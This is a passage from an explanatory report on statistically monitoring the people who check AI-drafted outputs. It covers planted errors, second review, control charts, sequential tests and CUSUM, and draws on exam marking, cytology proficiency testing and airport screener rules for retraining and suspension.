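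**The planted errors may be out of date.** The same researchers also had people search for two letters, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The benefit was greatest for the letter that appeared most often, and eye tracking suggested that people's attention went to items that looked like it. If a clinic plants mostly wrong doses, its doctors may get very good at finding wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing question. The measured catch rate will go up even if doctors catch no more of the other errors. The clinic needs to add the current model's errors as staff discover them and retire those the model no longer makes.

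It also needs to retire items that verifiers remember. Examiners sometimes see the same seed twice and may have learned its definitive mark after the first attempt. Benton therefore counted only each examiner's first attempt. Ofqual asks exam boards to submit every attempt, which could make marking look more consistent than it is.

**A planted error may get into real use.** The gun planted in an airport scan is only a picture, and exam boards ignore the mark an examiner gives a seed. A planted wrong dose is more dangerous, because approving a reply normally sends it to the patient. The software should therefore hold back every planted item, whatever the checker decides, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands in its experiment. Even then, a doctor might copy the text into another message, or a developer might use the approved replies to train the next model. Someone should check each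 day that the number of planted items withdrawn matches the number inserted, and keep planted items out of any training data.

**Sites may not report their results.** TSA required every airport to send its threat image results to a national database each month. GAO examined the years 2009 to 2014 and found that some airports had sent nothing for a whole year. In 2013, the worst year, nearly 14% of airports sent nothing, and others may have sent only part of their results.

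Results were missing for two main reasons. Some airports had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so they had switched the tests off and had no results to send. Others had older machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff had not uploaded them by hand. Both cases would have looked the same in the database. TSA had no procedure for checking which airports had reported, and it was using the incomplete results to choose new test images.

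After GAO's report, TSA began sending its regional offices a monthly list of airports with missing data. Staff in one region followed up on four airports, obtained results from three, and found that the fourth had had too few passengers. According to GAO, TSA also analysed several months of national results and concluded that the tests helped to keep screeners vigilant but were of little use for designing training. An employer of AI verifiers can avoid the original problem by recording how many planted items each person saw as well as how many they missed, so that a verifier who saw none doesn't appear to have a perfect record.

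### Blind second review

Some exam boards use blind second review for longer answers. They choose answers at random and give each to two examiners, neither of whom sees the other's mark. Blind second review is much less common than seeding. The 2017 exam data had about 80 marks on seeds for every double-marked answer.

Exam boards call it backreading when a senior examiner reviews a junior's finished marking, and Ofqual's definition does not require the senior examiner to be unaware of the first mark. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved an output may follow that verdict, much as verifiers follow the AI. The reviewer should see the AI's original output, because if the first verifier has already corrected the draft, the reviewer can't tell whether the AI made an error.

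The choice of which outputs to re-check matters even more. The verifier in the earlier example checks 10,000 outputs, stops 60 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 198 good ones. A supervisor who re-checks only the 258 rejected outputs can find every false alarm but none of the 40 misses, because the verifier approved those. This mistake is easy to make because rejected outputs tend to be sent back to someone anyway.

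The supervisor therefore has to sample the approved outputs as well. A random 2,000 of the 9,742 approved outputs would contain about eight misses. Scaling up gives an estimate of 39 misses and a catch rate of 60 / (60 + 39), or 61%. With so few misses in the sample, chance could easily have produced five or twelve instead of eight. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 78%.

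These figures are accurate only if the second reviewer finds every error, which is unlikely. One way round this is to have the second reviewer independently check all 10,000 outputs too. The share of the second reviewer's catches that the first verifier also caught is then an estimate of the first verifier's catch rate. If each finds 60 errors and 36 of them are the same, the estimate is 36 / 60, or 60%, which is correct.

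This works only if all errors are about equally hard to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and both people find all of them. The other 50 are hard, and each person finds ten. By chance, about two of those ten will be the same, so they have about 52 catches in common. The estimated catch rate is then 52 / 60, or 87%, although each person catches only 60% of the errors. About 32 errors remain unfound.

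Planted errors don't have this problem, because the employer knows they are there. But second review can uncover kinds of error that nobody has planted yet. It makes sense to use both, and to plant some of the errors found in second review.

### How many errors are enough

The precision of a catch rate depends on how many errors the verifier had a chance to catch. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of errors needed as *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*². If the catch rate is 80% and the employer wants to know it to within ten percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 61 errors.

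If 1% of outputs are wrong, a second reviewer has to check about 6,100 outputs to find 61 errors. The table shows how quickly this number grows.

| Margin of error | Errors needed | Outputs to re-check if 1% are wrong | Outputs to re-check if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 10 points | about 61 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| 5 points | about 246 | 24,600 | 246,000 |

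Planting errors provides cases for measuring a checker much faster than second review does. If a doctor checks 150 AI-drafted replies a day and one in 20 contains a planted error, the doctor will see 61 planted errors in about eight working days. If a colleague instead re-checks one reply in 20, finding 61 natural errors will take more than 800 working days, even if the colleague misses nothing. By then the clinic will probably be using a different model.

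Second review is more practical for a whole team. With 20 doctors, the same rate of re-checking would turn up 61 errors in about 41 working days, enough to estimate the team's average catch rate but not to identify which doctor needs help. Second review also works well for measuring false alarms, because correct outputs are plentiful. About 750 of them are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point.

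The formula accounts only for chance. If the sixty-one planted errors are unrealistic, the result will be a precise estimate of how often checkers catch unrealistic errors rather than real ones, and planting a thousand more of the same kind won't fix that.

### Complaints, appeals and accidents

Some errors become apparent only after release, when a patient's condition worsens, a program crashes or a user appeals against a ban. These cases show that a miss had consequences, but they are a poor way to estimate the number of misses.

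Appeals against exam grades in England are unusually well documented. After the summer 2025 exams, schools and colleges challenged 4.6% of grades in GCSEs, AS levels and A levels, the main exams for 16- to 18-year-olds, and exam boards changed 1.1% of all grades, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The 1.1% understates the share of grades that contained an error, because it leaves out errors in grades that nobody challenged. Exam boards changed about 24% of the challenged grades, but the rate for all grades should be lower, because schools presumably challenged the most doubtful ones. Sherwood (2026), in *How many exam grades include marking errors?*, criticises Ofqual's statistics for leaving that question unanswered.

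Exam boards raised 24.1% of the challenged GCSE grades and lowered fewer than 0.1%. But when a review changed the mark on an individual GCSE paper, the mark went down about 30% of the time, so examiners probably mark too generously more often than the grade changes suggest. A student who has received too high a grade has no reason to challenge it. Schools also tend to challenge results just below an important boundary, where losing a mark or two is unlikely to lower the grade. The GCSE grade they challenged most often was a 3, and many colleges and employers ask for a 4.

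Appeals against an AI company's safety decisions are likely to be lopsided in the same way. An innocent user who loses an account because a reviewer upheld a wrong flag may well appeal, but a dangerous user will keep quiet if the reviewer dismisses a correct one. The company would hear about wrongly upheld flags but not wrongly dismissed ones, and might respond by making reviewers too reluctant to uphold any flag.

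A change in the number of complaints can also be misleading. Suppose a clinic's doctors miss 40 faulty drafts in one month and patients report 10% of them, which makes four complaints. The next month the doctors miss only 20, but the clinic has added a "report a problem" button and patients report 30%, which makes six. The clinic may conclude that checking has got worse, even though the doctors missed half as many faulty drafts.

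Complaints also take time to arrive. Ofqual published its figures for the summer 2025 exams in December, when a few reviews were still unfinished. If a patient reports a mistake after three months, a doctor who checks 150 replies a day will have checked about 9,000 more by then. If the doctor has kept making the same mistake, many other patients may have received faulty replies.

A complaint is therefore most useful as a reason to search for similar errors. If a patient reports that a reply failed to ask about signs of a blood clot, the clinic can have a doctor reread every approved reply to a message that mentioned a swollen leg. The clinic may then be able to correct any other misses in time to help those patients, and it can add the faulty drafts to its planted items, with the patients' details removed.

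## Telling a real decline from chance

A verifier who missed three planted errors last month and eight this month may have got worse or may have been unlucky. A fixed rule, such as investigating anyone who misses two or more in a month, mostly flags the people who see the most planted errors. Suppose a competent verifier misses 10% of them. A part-timer who sees five a month has an 8% chance of missing at least two, and a full-time colleague who sees 60 has a 99% chance. If the part-timer's miss rate then rises to 25%, the rule will flag them in only 37% of months.

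### Control charts

The physicist Walter Shewhart devised a fairer method, the control chart, at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains the idea with signatures. Five signatures by the same person differ slightly, although the way that person writes hasn't changed. A sixth, forged by a colleague, is plainly different and must have its own explanation. A control chart separates these two kinds of variation by showing how much results normally vary.

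For a verifier, the employer plots each month's miss rate around a centre line at the expected rate *p*, and draws limits at:

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of planted errors the verifier saw that month. The square root is the standard deviation expected from chance alone, so the limits are wider for people who saw fewer planted errors. With an expected miss rate of 10%, the upper limit is about 50% for the part-timer, who saw five planted errors, and 21.6% for the full-time verifier, who saw 60. The part-timer exceeds the limit with three misses and the full-time verifier with 13.

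| | Five planted errors a month | 60 planted errors a month |
|---|---|---|
| "Two misses" rule flags someone who misses 10% | 8% of months | 99% of months |
| "Two misses" rule flags someone who misses 25% | 37% | almost 100% |
| Control chart flags someone who misses 10% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Control chart flags someone who misses 25% | 10% | 77% |

With this chart, competent people run about the same small risk of being wrongly flagged, however much they work. The chart still detects few real declines among part-timers, because five planted errors are too few to reliably distinguish a decline from chance. To detect more, the employer has to plant more errors or combine several months of results.

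Mohammed and colleagues advise against drawing the limits at two standard deviations to find more declines, because stable processes regularly produce results that far out and managers would then look for someone to blame. On a normal curve, about one result in 22 falls outside two standard deviations, compared with one in 370 outside three. Extra rules also add false alarms. *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, 2011) includes a rule to investigate when seven points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. If each point is equally likely to fall on either side, any given seven will do this by chance one time in 64.

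Control charts are well established outside factories. Mohammed and colleagues charted death rates among older women under the care of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of his patients, and found them outside the control limits in 1993 and from 1995 to 1998. *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, by Omar, applies Shewhart's charts to exam raters. There is also some evidence that charts improve results. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*. Patients had fewer major complications when their surgical teams received charts of their results, but those teams also received feedback, which may have mattered more than the charts.

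### A sequential test on planted errors

A monthly chart is slow, because a verifier who gets worse on the second of the month will carry on until the end of it. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, gives an updated answer after every planted error. It has four steps:

1. The employer chooses an acceptable miss rate, here 10%, and an unacceptable one, here 25%.
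2. It chooses the risk of flagging someone at the acceptable rate (α, here 5%) and of clearing someone at the unacceptable rate (β, here 10%).
3. Each miss adds ln(0.25 / 0.10), or about 0.92, to a running total. Each catch adds ln(0.75 / 0.90), which subtracts about 0.18.
4. A total above ln((1 − β) / α), or 2.89, signals decline. A total below ln(β / (1 − α)), or −2.25, clears the verifier. Between the two, the test continues.

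The numbers in the third step measure how strongly each result points to decline. A miss is two and a half times as likely from someone at the unacceptable rate, while a catch is only slightly less likely, so it takes about five catches to cancel one miss. Here is the test on an invented verifier:

| Planted errors | Result | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five catches | −0.91 | −0.91 |
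| 6 | Miss | +0.92 | 0.00 |
| 7–9 | Three catches | −0.55 | −0.54 |
| 10 | Miss | +0.92 | 0.37 |
| 11–12 | Two catches | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| 13 | Miss | +0.92 | 0.93 |
| 14–16 | Three catches | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| 17–18 | Two misses | +1.83 | 2.21 |
| 19 | Catch | −0.18 | 2.03 |
| 20 | Miss | +0.92 | 2.95 |

The total passes 2.89 at the twentieth planted error, which is the verifier's sixth miss. If the verifier had caught that error, the total would have been 1.85 and the test would have continued. A verifier who catches the first 13 planted errors is cleared at that point, and one who misses the first four is flagged.

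The test needs an average of about 26 planted errors to reach a decision on a verifier who misses errors at the unacceptable rate, and about 28 for one at the acceptable rate. A fixed-length test with the same risks of a wrong decision needs about 55. A verifier whose real miss rate is about 17% takes the longest to judge, with an average of 39 planted errors, and could get either result. That is tolerable if the employer doesn't mind which result such verifiers get. Otherwise, the employer should set the two rates closer together and accept a longer test.

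The test above treats every planted error as equally hard. Surgeons' patients differ in the same way, and Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe a standard adjustment. If *p* is the usual miss rate for a particular item and decline multiplies the odds of a miss by *R*, a miss adds ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) and a catch adds ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)). Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds, so *R* is 3:

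| Usual miss rate for the item | A miss adds | A catch subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Missing an obvious error now counts heavily against a verifier, while catching one counts for almost nothing. The employer can use other people's results on an item to estimate its usual miss rate.

### Cumulative sum charts

The sequential test ends once it has cleared someone, but a verifier cleared in March can decline in April. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, continues indefinitely. It uses the same additions and subtractions, which the formula calls *W*, but the total *S* can never fall below zero:

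*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

The employer investigates when *S* passes a chosen limit. Without the floor at zero, someone who caught 100 planted errors in a row would have an *S* of about −18 and would have to miss the next 20 to get back to zero. With the floor, four misses in a row bring *S* to at least 3.67, whatever came before. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) reports simulations in which a risk-adjusted CUSUM was much better at detecting changes in surgical results than a widely used running total without a floor.

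The chart never stops, so even a competent verifier will eventually cross the limit by chance. The employer therefore has to choose a limit that keeps false alarms rare but still catches real declines quickly. Cordier and colleagues charted 45 surgeons in Lyon, with limits set to detect a doubling or halving of major complications. Over 14 months and 145 operations, one surgeon's chart signalled deterioration twice and improvement three times. Some of these signals were probably chance, since there were five in so few operations and each deterioration amounted to only two or three more complications than expected. Two of the improvements began when the surgeon returned from holiday, which would fit a benefit from rest but could also be chance.

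Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, show how much the choice of method matters. They applied seven methods to the 371 heart transplants that a London hospital carried out between 1986 and 2000. The benchmark was a death rate of 15% within 30 days, and the actual rate was 21%. Six of the methods signalled too many deaths at some point:

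| Method | First signal, at operation number | Risk of a false alarm over the series |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate significantly different from 15% | 16 | 17% |
| Death rate significantly above 20% | 19 | 28% |
| Sequential test of 15% against 20% | 56 | 5% |
| CUSUM | 57 | 11% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | 2.3% |
| Eight deaths in ten operations | 230 | 0.2% |

The first two methods were the quickest but also the most likely to raise a false alarm. Both used an ordinary 5% significance test, and repeating that test after every operation raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%. The seventh method looked for changes in the hospital's own death rate and signalled only an improvement.

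Poloniecki and colleagues calculate that their CUSUM chart would run for an average of 3,662 operations before a false alarm and would take an average of 29 operations to detect a rise in the death rate to 20%. The second figure looks far too low. With the chart's settings, an alarm after 29 operations would require about 15 deaths, but a 20% death rate would produce about six.

The hospital had suspended transplants because of concern about recent deaths. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test prompted by bad results. The same problem arises when a supervisor hears about one terrible miss and then searches that verifier's records for a pattern. The employer therefore has to choose its test and limits in advance.

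### Testing many people at once

With a 5% risk of a false alarm, every competent person faces that risk in every test. An employer that tests 200 competent verifiers each month will wrongly flag about ten of them each time. Over a year, each verifier has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

Suppose that ten of the 200 really have declined and the test detects 90% of such people. It will flag nine of them, along with about ten of the 190 who are still competent. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the test works as designed. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, found a similar problem in a US rating system that gave one star to 10–15% of hospitals and five stars to another 10–15%. They estimate that between a third and a half of these one-star and five-star ratings were due to chance.

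Their task was larger, because England's health regulator was monitoring about 200,000 CUSUMs, one for each combination of hospital trust and patient group. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, and found that keeping it below 10% usually meant a threshold of about one in 1,000. For 200 competent verifiers, that threshold would mean one wrongful flag every five months. But the upper limit in the sequential test would rise from 2.89 to 6.80, and a verifier at the unacceptable rate would be given about 64 planted errors, instead of 26, before the test ended.

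Repeating the test on new items for anyone it flags takes less work. A competent verifier has a 5% chance of failing each test and a 0.25% chance of failing both. Among 200 competent verifiers, that averages one person every two months. Requiring two failures lowers the share of declined verifiers found from 90% to 81%. The regulator that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe also checked its alerts before acting on them, and pursued 42 of one year's 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned.

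### Why the worst scores improve by themselves

Suppose an employer gives 60 planted errors to each of 200 verifiers, all of whom have a true miss rate of 10%. The 20 with the worst results will miss about 17% through bad luck alone. The employer sends them on a course that teaches them nothing. The next month they miss about 10%, because there is no reason for the same people to be unlucky again, so the course appears to have cut their misses by 40%.

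Verifiers whom an employer selects for an extreme score tend to score closer to their usual level the next time, even without training, because of regression to the mean. To find out whether a training course works, the employer could send a random half of the flagged verifiers first and compare their later scores with those of the half still waiting.

Good luck causes the opposite mistake, making a return to normal look like a decline. From 2005, English hospitals had targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, based on each hospital's count in a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trust in Somerset that had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, and the 23 became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target each time. The trust was probably lucky in its baseline year. A verifier whose baseline comes from one very good month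 will also seem to decline when their results return to normal, so a baseline needs several months of results.

Partial pooling corrects for luck by moving each person's score towards the team average, with the largest adjustments for people who have the least data. A simple version is:

estimate = *w* × own miss rate + (1 − *w*) × team miss rate, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

The number *k* depends on how much verifiers really differ. Suppose the team average is 10% and scores on 60 planted errors have a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce 3.9, so the real differences have a standard deviation of √(6.3² − 3.9²), or about 5 points. That makes *k* about 35. Three people who each missed 20% then get quite different estimates:

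| Planted errors seen | Missed | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 11% |
| 60 | 12 | 16% |
| 300 | 60 | 19% |

Pooled estimates are more accurate on average than the raw scores, but they can hide a newcomer who is bad at the job, because a few results barely move that person's estimate away from the team average. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also recommend limiting the influence of extreme scores when calculating the spread. Otherwise, a few very poor verifiers would make large differences seem normal. Pooling works best for estimating how good verifiers are, and the sequential test or CUSUM is better for deciding when to investigate one.

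### What else can change a score

Even when chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise in missed errors, the cause may be a change in the mix of errors rather than in the verifier. Suppose a doctor misses 5% of wrong doses and 30% of omissions. If 80 of 100 planted errors are wrong doses and 20 are omissions, the doctor misses 10. If the clinic then switches to 20 wrong doses and 80 omissions, the same doctor misses 25. The sequential test would probably signal a decline, although the doctor is still as good at finding each kind of error.

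Monitoring can flag people who have done nothing wrong. After the family doctor Harold Shipman was convicted of murder, a pilot study of death rates among family doctors' patients flagged many other doctors. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the reasons were blameless, such as caring for elderly people in care homes.

A new AI version can have the same effect by making subtler mistakes, and so can a new rule. If a clinic decides in June that replies about chest pain must say when to call an ambulance, a draft without that advice would have been correct in May but is now wrong. A doctor who approves it is counted as missing an error, even though their checking hasn't changed and they may not have heard about the rule.

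| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The person | Give colleagues the same items. Only this verifier should do worse than before. |
| The mix of cases | Compare miss rates separately for each kind of error. They should be unchanged. |
| A new AI version | Mix in errors from the old version. The verifier should do as well on those as before. |
| A changed rule or answer key | Score the same verdicts against the old key. The decline should disappear. |

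The date when scores changed can also help identify the cause, since a new model or rule should affect everyone who works with it at about the same time. But one person's score can also fall because of the work they receive, for example if only they move to a night shift with more urgent messages. The clinic should introduce new models and new rules a few weeks apart where it can, because if both start on the same day, the date won't show which one changed the scores.

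### When the whole team drifts

Employers often compare verifiers only with one another because this needs no outside standard, but the comparison can hide a decline they all share. If all 200 verifiers on a team go from missing 10% of errors to missing 25%, the team average also rises to 25%, and a chart centred on that average shows every verifier as normal. A bonus for the best ten could go to people who all miss more errors than the average verifier did a year earlier.

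Comparing verifiers with their own past results would reveal a decline in results, but not whether the verifiers had got worse or the errors had become harder to catch. To find out, the employer can keep a set of last year's outputs, with the answer key used then, and give the outputs to verifiers who haven't seen them. If the team does as well as last year's team on the old outputs but worse on new ones, the new outputs are probably harder to check. If it does worse on both, the verifiers or the standard they apply have probably changed.

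School testing programmes have long done something similar. Schafer and colleagues describe how Maryland had its current raters score a sample of the previous year's papers, then used the results to adjust for differences between the two years' raters. An employer without an agreed answer key for its old outputs can also compare new verdicts with the original ones.

The choice of which old outputs to recheck can create the appearance of drift, as Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Suppose last year's team approved 900 of 1,000 outputs and rejected 100. This year's team is equally strict but disagrees with last year's on some borderline cases. It reverses 36 of the approvals (4%) and 36 of the rejections (36%), so the number of rejections stays at 100. But if it rechecked only a sample with equal numbers of old approvals and rejections,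 it would reverse more rejections than approvals and appear more lenient.

But the employer may prefer to recheck 500 approvals and 500 rejections, because rejections are rare and it wants plenty of them. Suppose the new team rejects 20 of the old approvals and approves 180 of the old rejections. Total rejections fall from 500 to 340, and the team seems to have become much more lenient. This is regression to the mean again, since many of the original rejections were close calls that could have been approvals.

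Donoghue and Sgammato propose comparing each group with second reviews from the original period. If last year's second reviewers also approved 36% of the outputs that a colleague had rejected, there is no sign of drift. If the figure was 20% last year and is 36% now, the team has probably become more lenient. In their simulations, this method kept false alarms under control whatever mix of old responses the tester chose, while the usual comparison did so only when the mix matched the original scores. They note that the same problem arises when a testing company replaces one automated scoring system with another.

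Shared drift can be too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others over several years. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with a range of more than 400. These findings come from the company's own summary, and the raters worked to a stable set of criteria. A team checking AI output may get new rules and a new model several times a year, so its standard has more chances to shift.

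## Retraining, suspension and loss of permission to verify

An employer with good evidence that a verifier has got worse at the job has to decide whether that person can keep working while it deals with the problem. Permission to verify is the licence, certificate or internal authorisation that lets a person's verdicts count. US law has unusually detailed rules on when people who read cervical smears lose this permission and how they get it back.

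### The ladder for people who read cervical smears

In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US laboratories were missing cervical cancers, and blamed heavy workloads, weak quality control and poorly educated staff. Congress responded with a 1988 law that requires testing of the people who read smears as well as their laboratories. Most of these people are cytotechnologists, who search slides for abnormal cells, or pathologists, the doctors who make the final diagnosis. Some pathologists work without a cytotechnologist and do both jobs.

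The rule is section 493.855 of the federal health regulations. In the August 2026 text published in eCFR's *Title 42*, it has four stages:

1. **Annual test.** Everyone who reads smears takes a test at their laboratory at least once a year. They have up to two hours to judge ten slides, and the pass mark is 90%.
2. **First failure.** The laboratory must schedule another ten-slide test within 45 days of hearing about the failure. Meanwhile, the person can go on reading patients' slides as usual.
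3. **Second failure.** The laboratory must train the person in whatever they got wrong. Someone else re-examines every slide the person reads from then on, until the person scores at least 90% on a 20-slide test, with a limit of four hours.
4. **Third failure.** A person who fails the 20-slide test must stop reading smears immediately. To return, they need at least 35 hours of formal continuing education and a score of at least 90% on another 20-slide test.

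Missing a retest without a good excuse counts as failing it. A laboratory that doesn't test its staff, or skips any of the required steps, can lose its certificate for this work and its payments from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

A ten-slide test often gives the wrong result, but people must stop only after failing three in a row. The table shows how likely two people are to reach each stage in a year, assuming every slide is equally hard and neither person improves between tests.

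| | Right on 95% of slides | Right on 80% of slides |
|---|---|---|
| Has to take a second test | 9% | 62% |
| Has every slide re-examined | 0.7% | 39% |
| Has to stop reading smears | 0.06% | 31% |

The ladder protects competent people very well, but the weaker person, who is wrong four times as often, still has more than a two-in-three chance of keeping full or supervised permission for another year.

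### What the results show

The test became compulsory nationwide only in 2005. That year, according to *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, 7% of cytotechnologists, 10% of pathologists who worked with a cytotechnologist and 33% of those who worked without one failed the first test. The later figures come from *Final 2006 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* and *Final 2007 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* (2008).

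| | Failed the first test | Failed the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,177 of 12,831 (9%) | 110 of 1,128 (10%) |
| 2006 | 678 of 12,572 (5%) | 36 of 615 (6%) |
| 2007 | 453 of 12,460 (4%) | 19 of 434 (4%) |

People who failed the first test did almost as well on the second as everyone had done on the first. If most of them had been bad at the job and stayed bad, far more would have failed again. Many may have been unlucky the first time, but they also had up to 45 days to study, and some of the weakest may never have taken the second test.

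Even fewer people reached the later stages. In 2005, 110 people failed the second test, but only 60 took the third, and eight of them failed. The government had given everyone until the end of 2006 to pass, so some of the other 50 may have taken the third test later. Others may have given up reading smears. A rule like this can lead people to quit before the final stage, and a count of suspensions would not include them.

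Failure rates have stayed low. In 2025, 290 of 8,535 people (3.4%) failed the first test, according to *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Pathologists without a cytotechnologist did much worse, with 29 of 183 (15.8%) failing. Their failure rate averaged 9.6% from 2015 to 2023, calculated from counts in CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*. A control chart centred on that average would have an upper limit of about 16.1% for a group this small, so the 2025 result falls just inside it.

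CMS (2009) argued that the fall in failure rates after 2005 showed the importance of testing. The programme may have made people study, and some may have got better at their work. Those tested also became used to the test, and the weakest may have left. The number of pathologists tested without a cytotechnologist fell from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, though laboratories may have had other reasons for changing how they worked.

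There is better evidence that test scores reflect how well people do their work. In the 1990s, a government contractor re-examined, for each of 85 people, 500 slides they had already read at work, and found that the results correlated moderately with their test scores. That supports using the test as a reason to look more closely at someone, but it is a weak basis for ending their career.

### The failed attempt to change the rule

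CMS's proposal *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) would have replaced the annual ten-slide test with a 20-slide test every two years. It kept the 90% pass mark and the penalties for repeated failure.

It would also have changed the scoring. A correct answer on the ten-slide test is worth ten points, but a person who calls a cancer or high-grade lesion normal loses five. Someone who makes that one mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails. In preliminary results for 2005 from CDC, the US public health agency, 56% of the cytotechnologists who failed had made this mistake. On the proposed 20-slide test, someone who made only that mistake would have scored 90 and passed.

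Cytotechnologists who make the opposite mistake, calling a normal slide abnormal, still receive some of the points because a pathologist would review the slide anyway. Anyone in doubt can therefore protect their score by answering "abnormal". If the pathologist agrees with the wrong answer, a healthy woman may have an unnecessary procedure, and CMS noted that some of these procedures can cause infertility. The proposal would have given less credit for these wrong answers.

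Pathologists had other objections besides the scoring. In CAP Today's *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS* (2009), the College of American Pathologists argued that even 20 slides were too few to judge a person fairly. It added that people taking the test can't consult colleagues or reference books, as they can at work, and that nobody had shown that skills decline significantly within a year. New York's testing programme had told the government's advisers that failure rates didn't tend to rise after it switched from testing every year to every two years.

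The College has an interest in the outcome because its members have to take the test. But it also sells one of the two approved tests, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, so abolishing the requirement could cost it money.

*In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) reports that CMS received 690 submissions, most of which asked it to replace the test with continuing education. The agency replied that the 1988 law requires a test, and withdrew the whole proposal in April 2011. The annual ten-slide test therefore remained, although both the agency and its critics had acknowledged that a longer test would better identify weak readers. CMS kept some smaller changes, such as requiring test providers to remove slides that don't work well and to explain in writing how to appeal.

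Good test material can also be hard to supply. The government estimated that a national programme needed 26,000 slides with agreed diagnoses. In 1993 it asked companies to bid for the work of collecting them, and none did. The first national test took place 17 years after the law was passed. An employer of AI verifiers can copy its test items for free, but it has to agree on new ones whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

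### Airport screeners

The rule for US airport screeners is stricter about a first failure. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a screener who fails one operational test, such as an undercover tester's attempt to carry a gun through a checkpoint, may not perform the tested function again until they have completed remedial training. However, the law doesn't require them to pass another operational test before returning.

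A single test is very weak evidence of a screener's ability. A screener who finds 90% of test weapons will fail about one test in ten, and one who finds only half will still pass about half the tests. The rule is still reasonable if one failure leads only to a few hours of training, but it would be much harder to defend if one failure meant a month without pay.

Screeners must also pass an annual review to keep their jobs, which caused a dispute in early 2004. Government Executive's *Airport screeners slam TSA recertification program* reports that 62 of the first 122 screeners tested at New York's LaGuardia airport had failed, according to one of their colleagues. Those who failed twice were supposed to be dismissed automatically. But TSA, which employs the screeners, said 99.5% of them passed on the first or second attempt. Several screeners claimed TSA had made the second test easier to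 avoid losing so many people.

Both sets of numbers could be true, but if half of all screeners had failed at first, about 99% of those would have had to pass the second time. That could happen if the second test was too easy or if the first was unfair. TSA later acknowledged that testers had been judging screeners by different versions of its procedures. The 99.5% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how many screeners were good at their jobs.

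The TSA didn't tell screeners why they had failed its annual recertification test. According to Government Executive's *TSA revamps annual screener recertification tests*, the agency withheld the results so that nobody could accuse it of training people to pass the test. Instead, it gave screeners who failed at least four hours of remedial training. A screener in Lansing, Michigan, who failed both attempts and faced dismissal, complained that they hadn't known what to study.

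Pass rates continued to depend on how the agency ran the review. GAO reports that they dipped in 2010, when TSA staff took over from an outside contractor and marked less flexibly. They rose by a similar amount in 2015, after TSA allowed screeners up to two practice runs before the scored attempt on practical tests. TSA officials said the changes reduced anxiety that had been affecting performance. They may be right, but a change in the pass rate is poor evidence of a change in skill if the test changed at the same time.

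TSA has also had trouble showing that retraining took place. In 2005, GAO found that the agency couldn't document that screeners had received the remedial training required by law, partly because its policy didn't make anyone responsible for checking. In 2020, GAO was still recommending that TSA document how it monitored whether required training was completed. An employer that suspends a verifier until they are retrained needs to record both the suspension and the retraining, preferably in the software that controls who can approve outputs.

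### Exam markers and pharmacy technicians

English exam boards can stop an examiner much sooner, because they test examiners with planted answers as they work. According to Ofqual, a stopped examiner may have to retrain and pass a check before continuing. This can happen within a marking period of a few weeks, while a cytotechnologist whose skill declines just after an annual test could work for most of a year before the next one.

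A suspension can also cover only part of a person's work. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* describes how the Welsh exam board has examiners mark eight planted answers for each question. Anyone who gets too many wrong must stop marking that question until they have discussed the problem with a senior examiner. The board may permanently bar them from that question, but they can continue with others they mark accurately. Only an examiner who is inaccurate on every question has to stop altogether.

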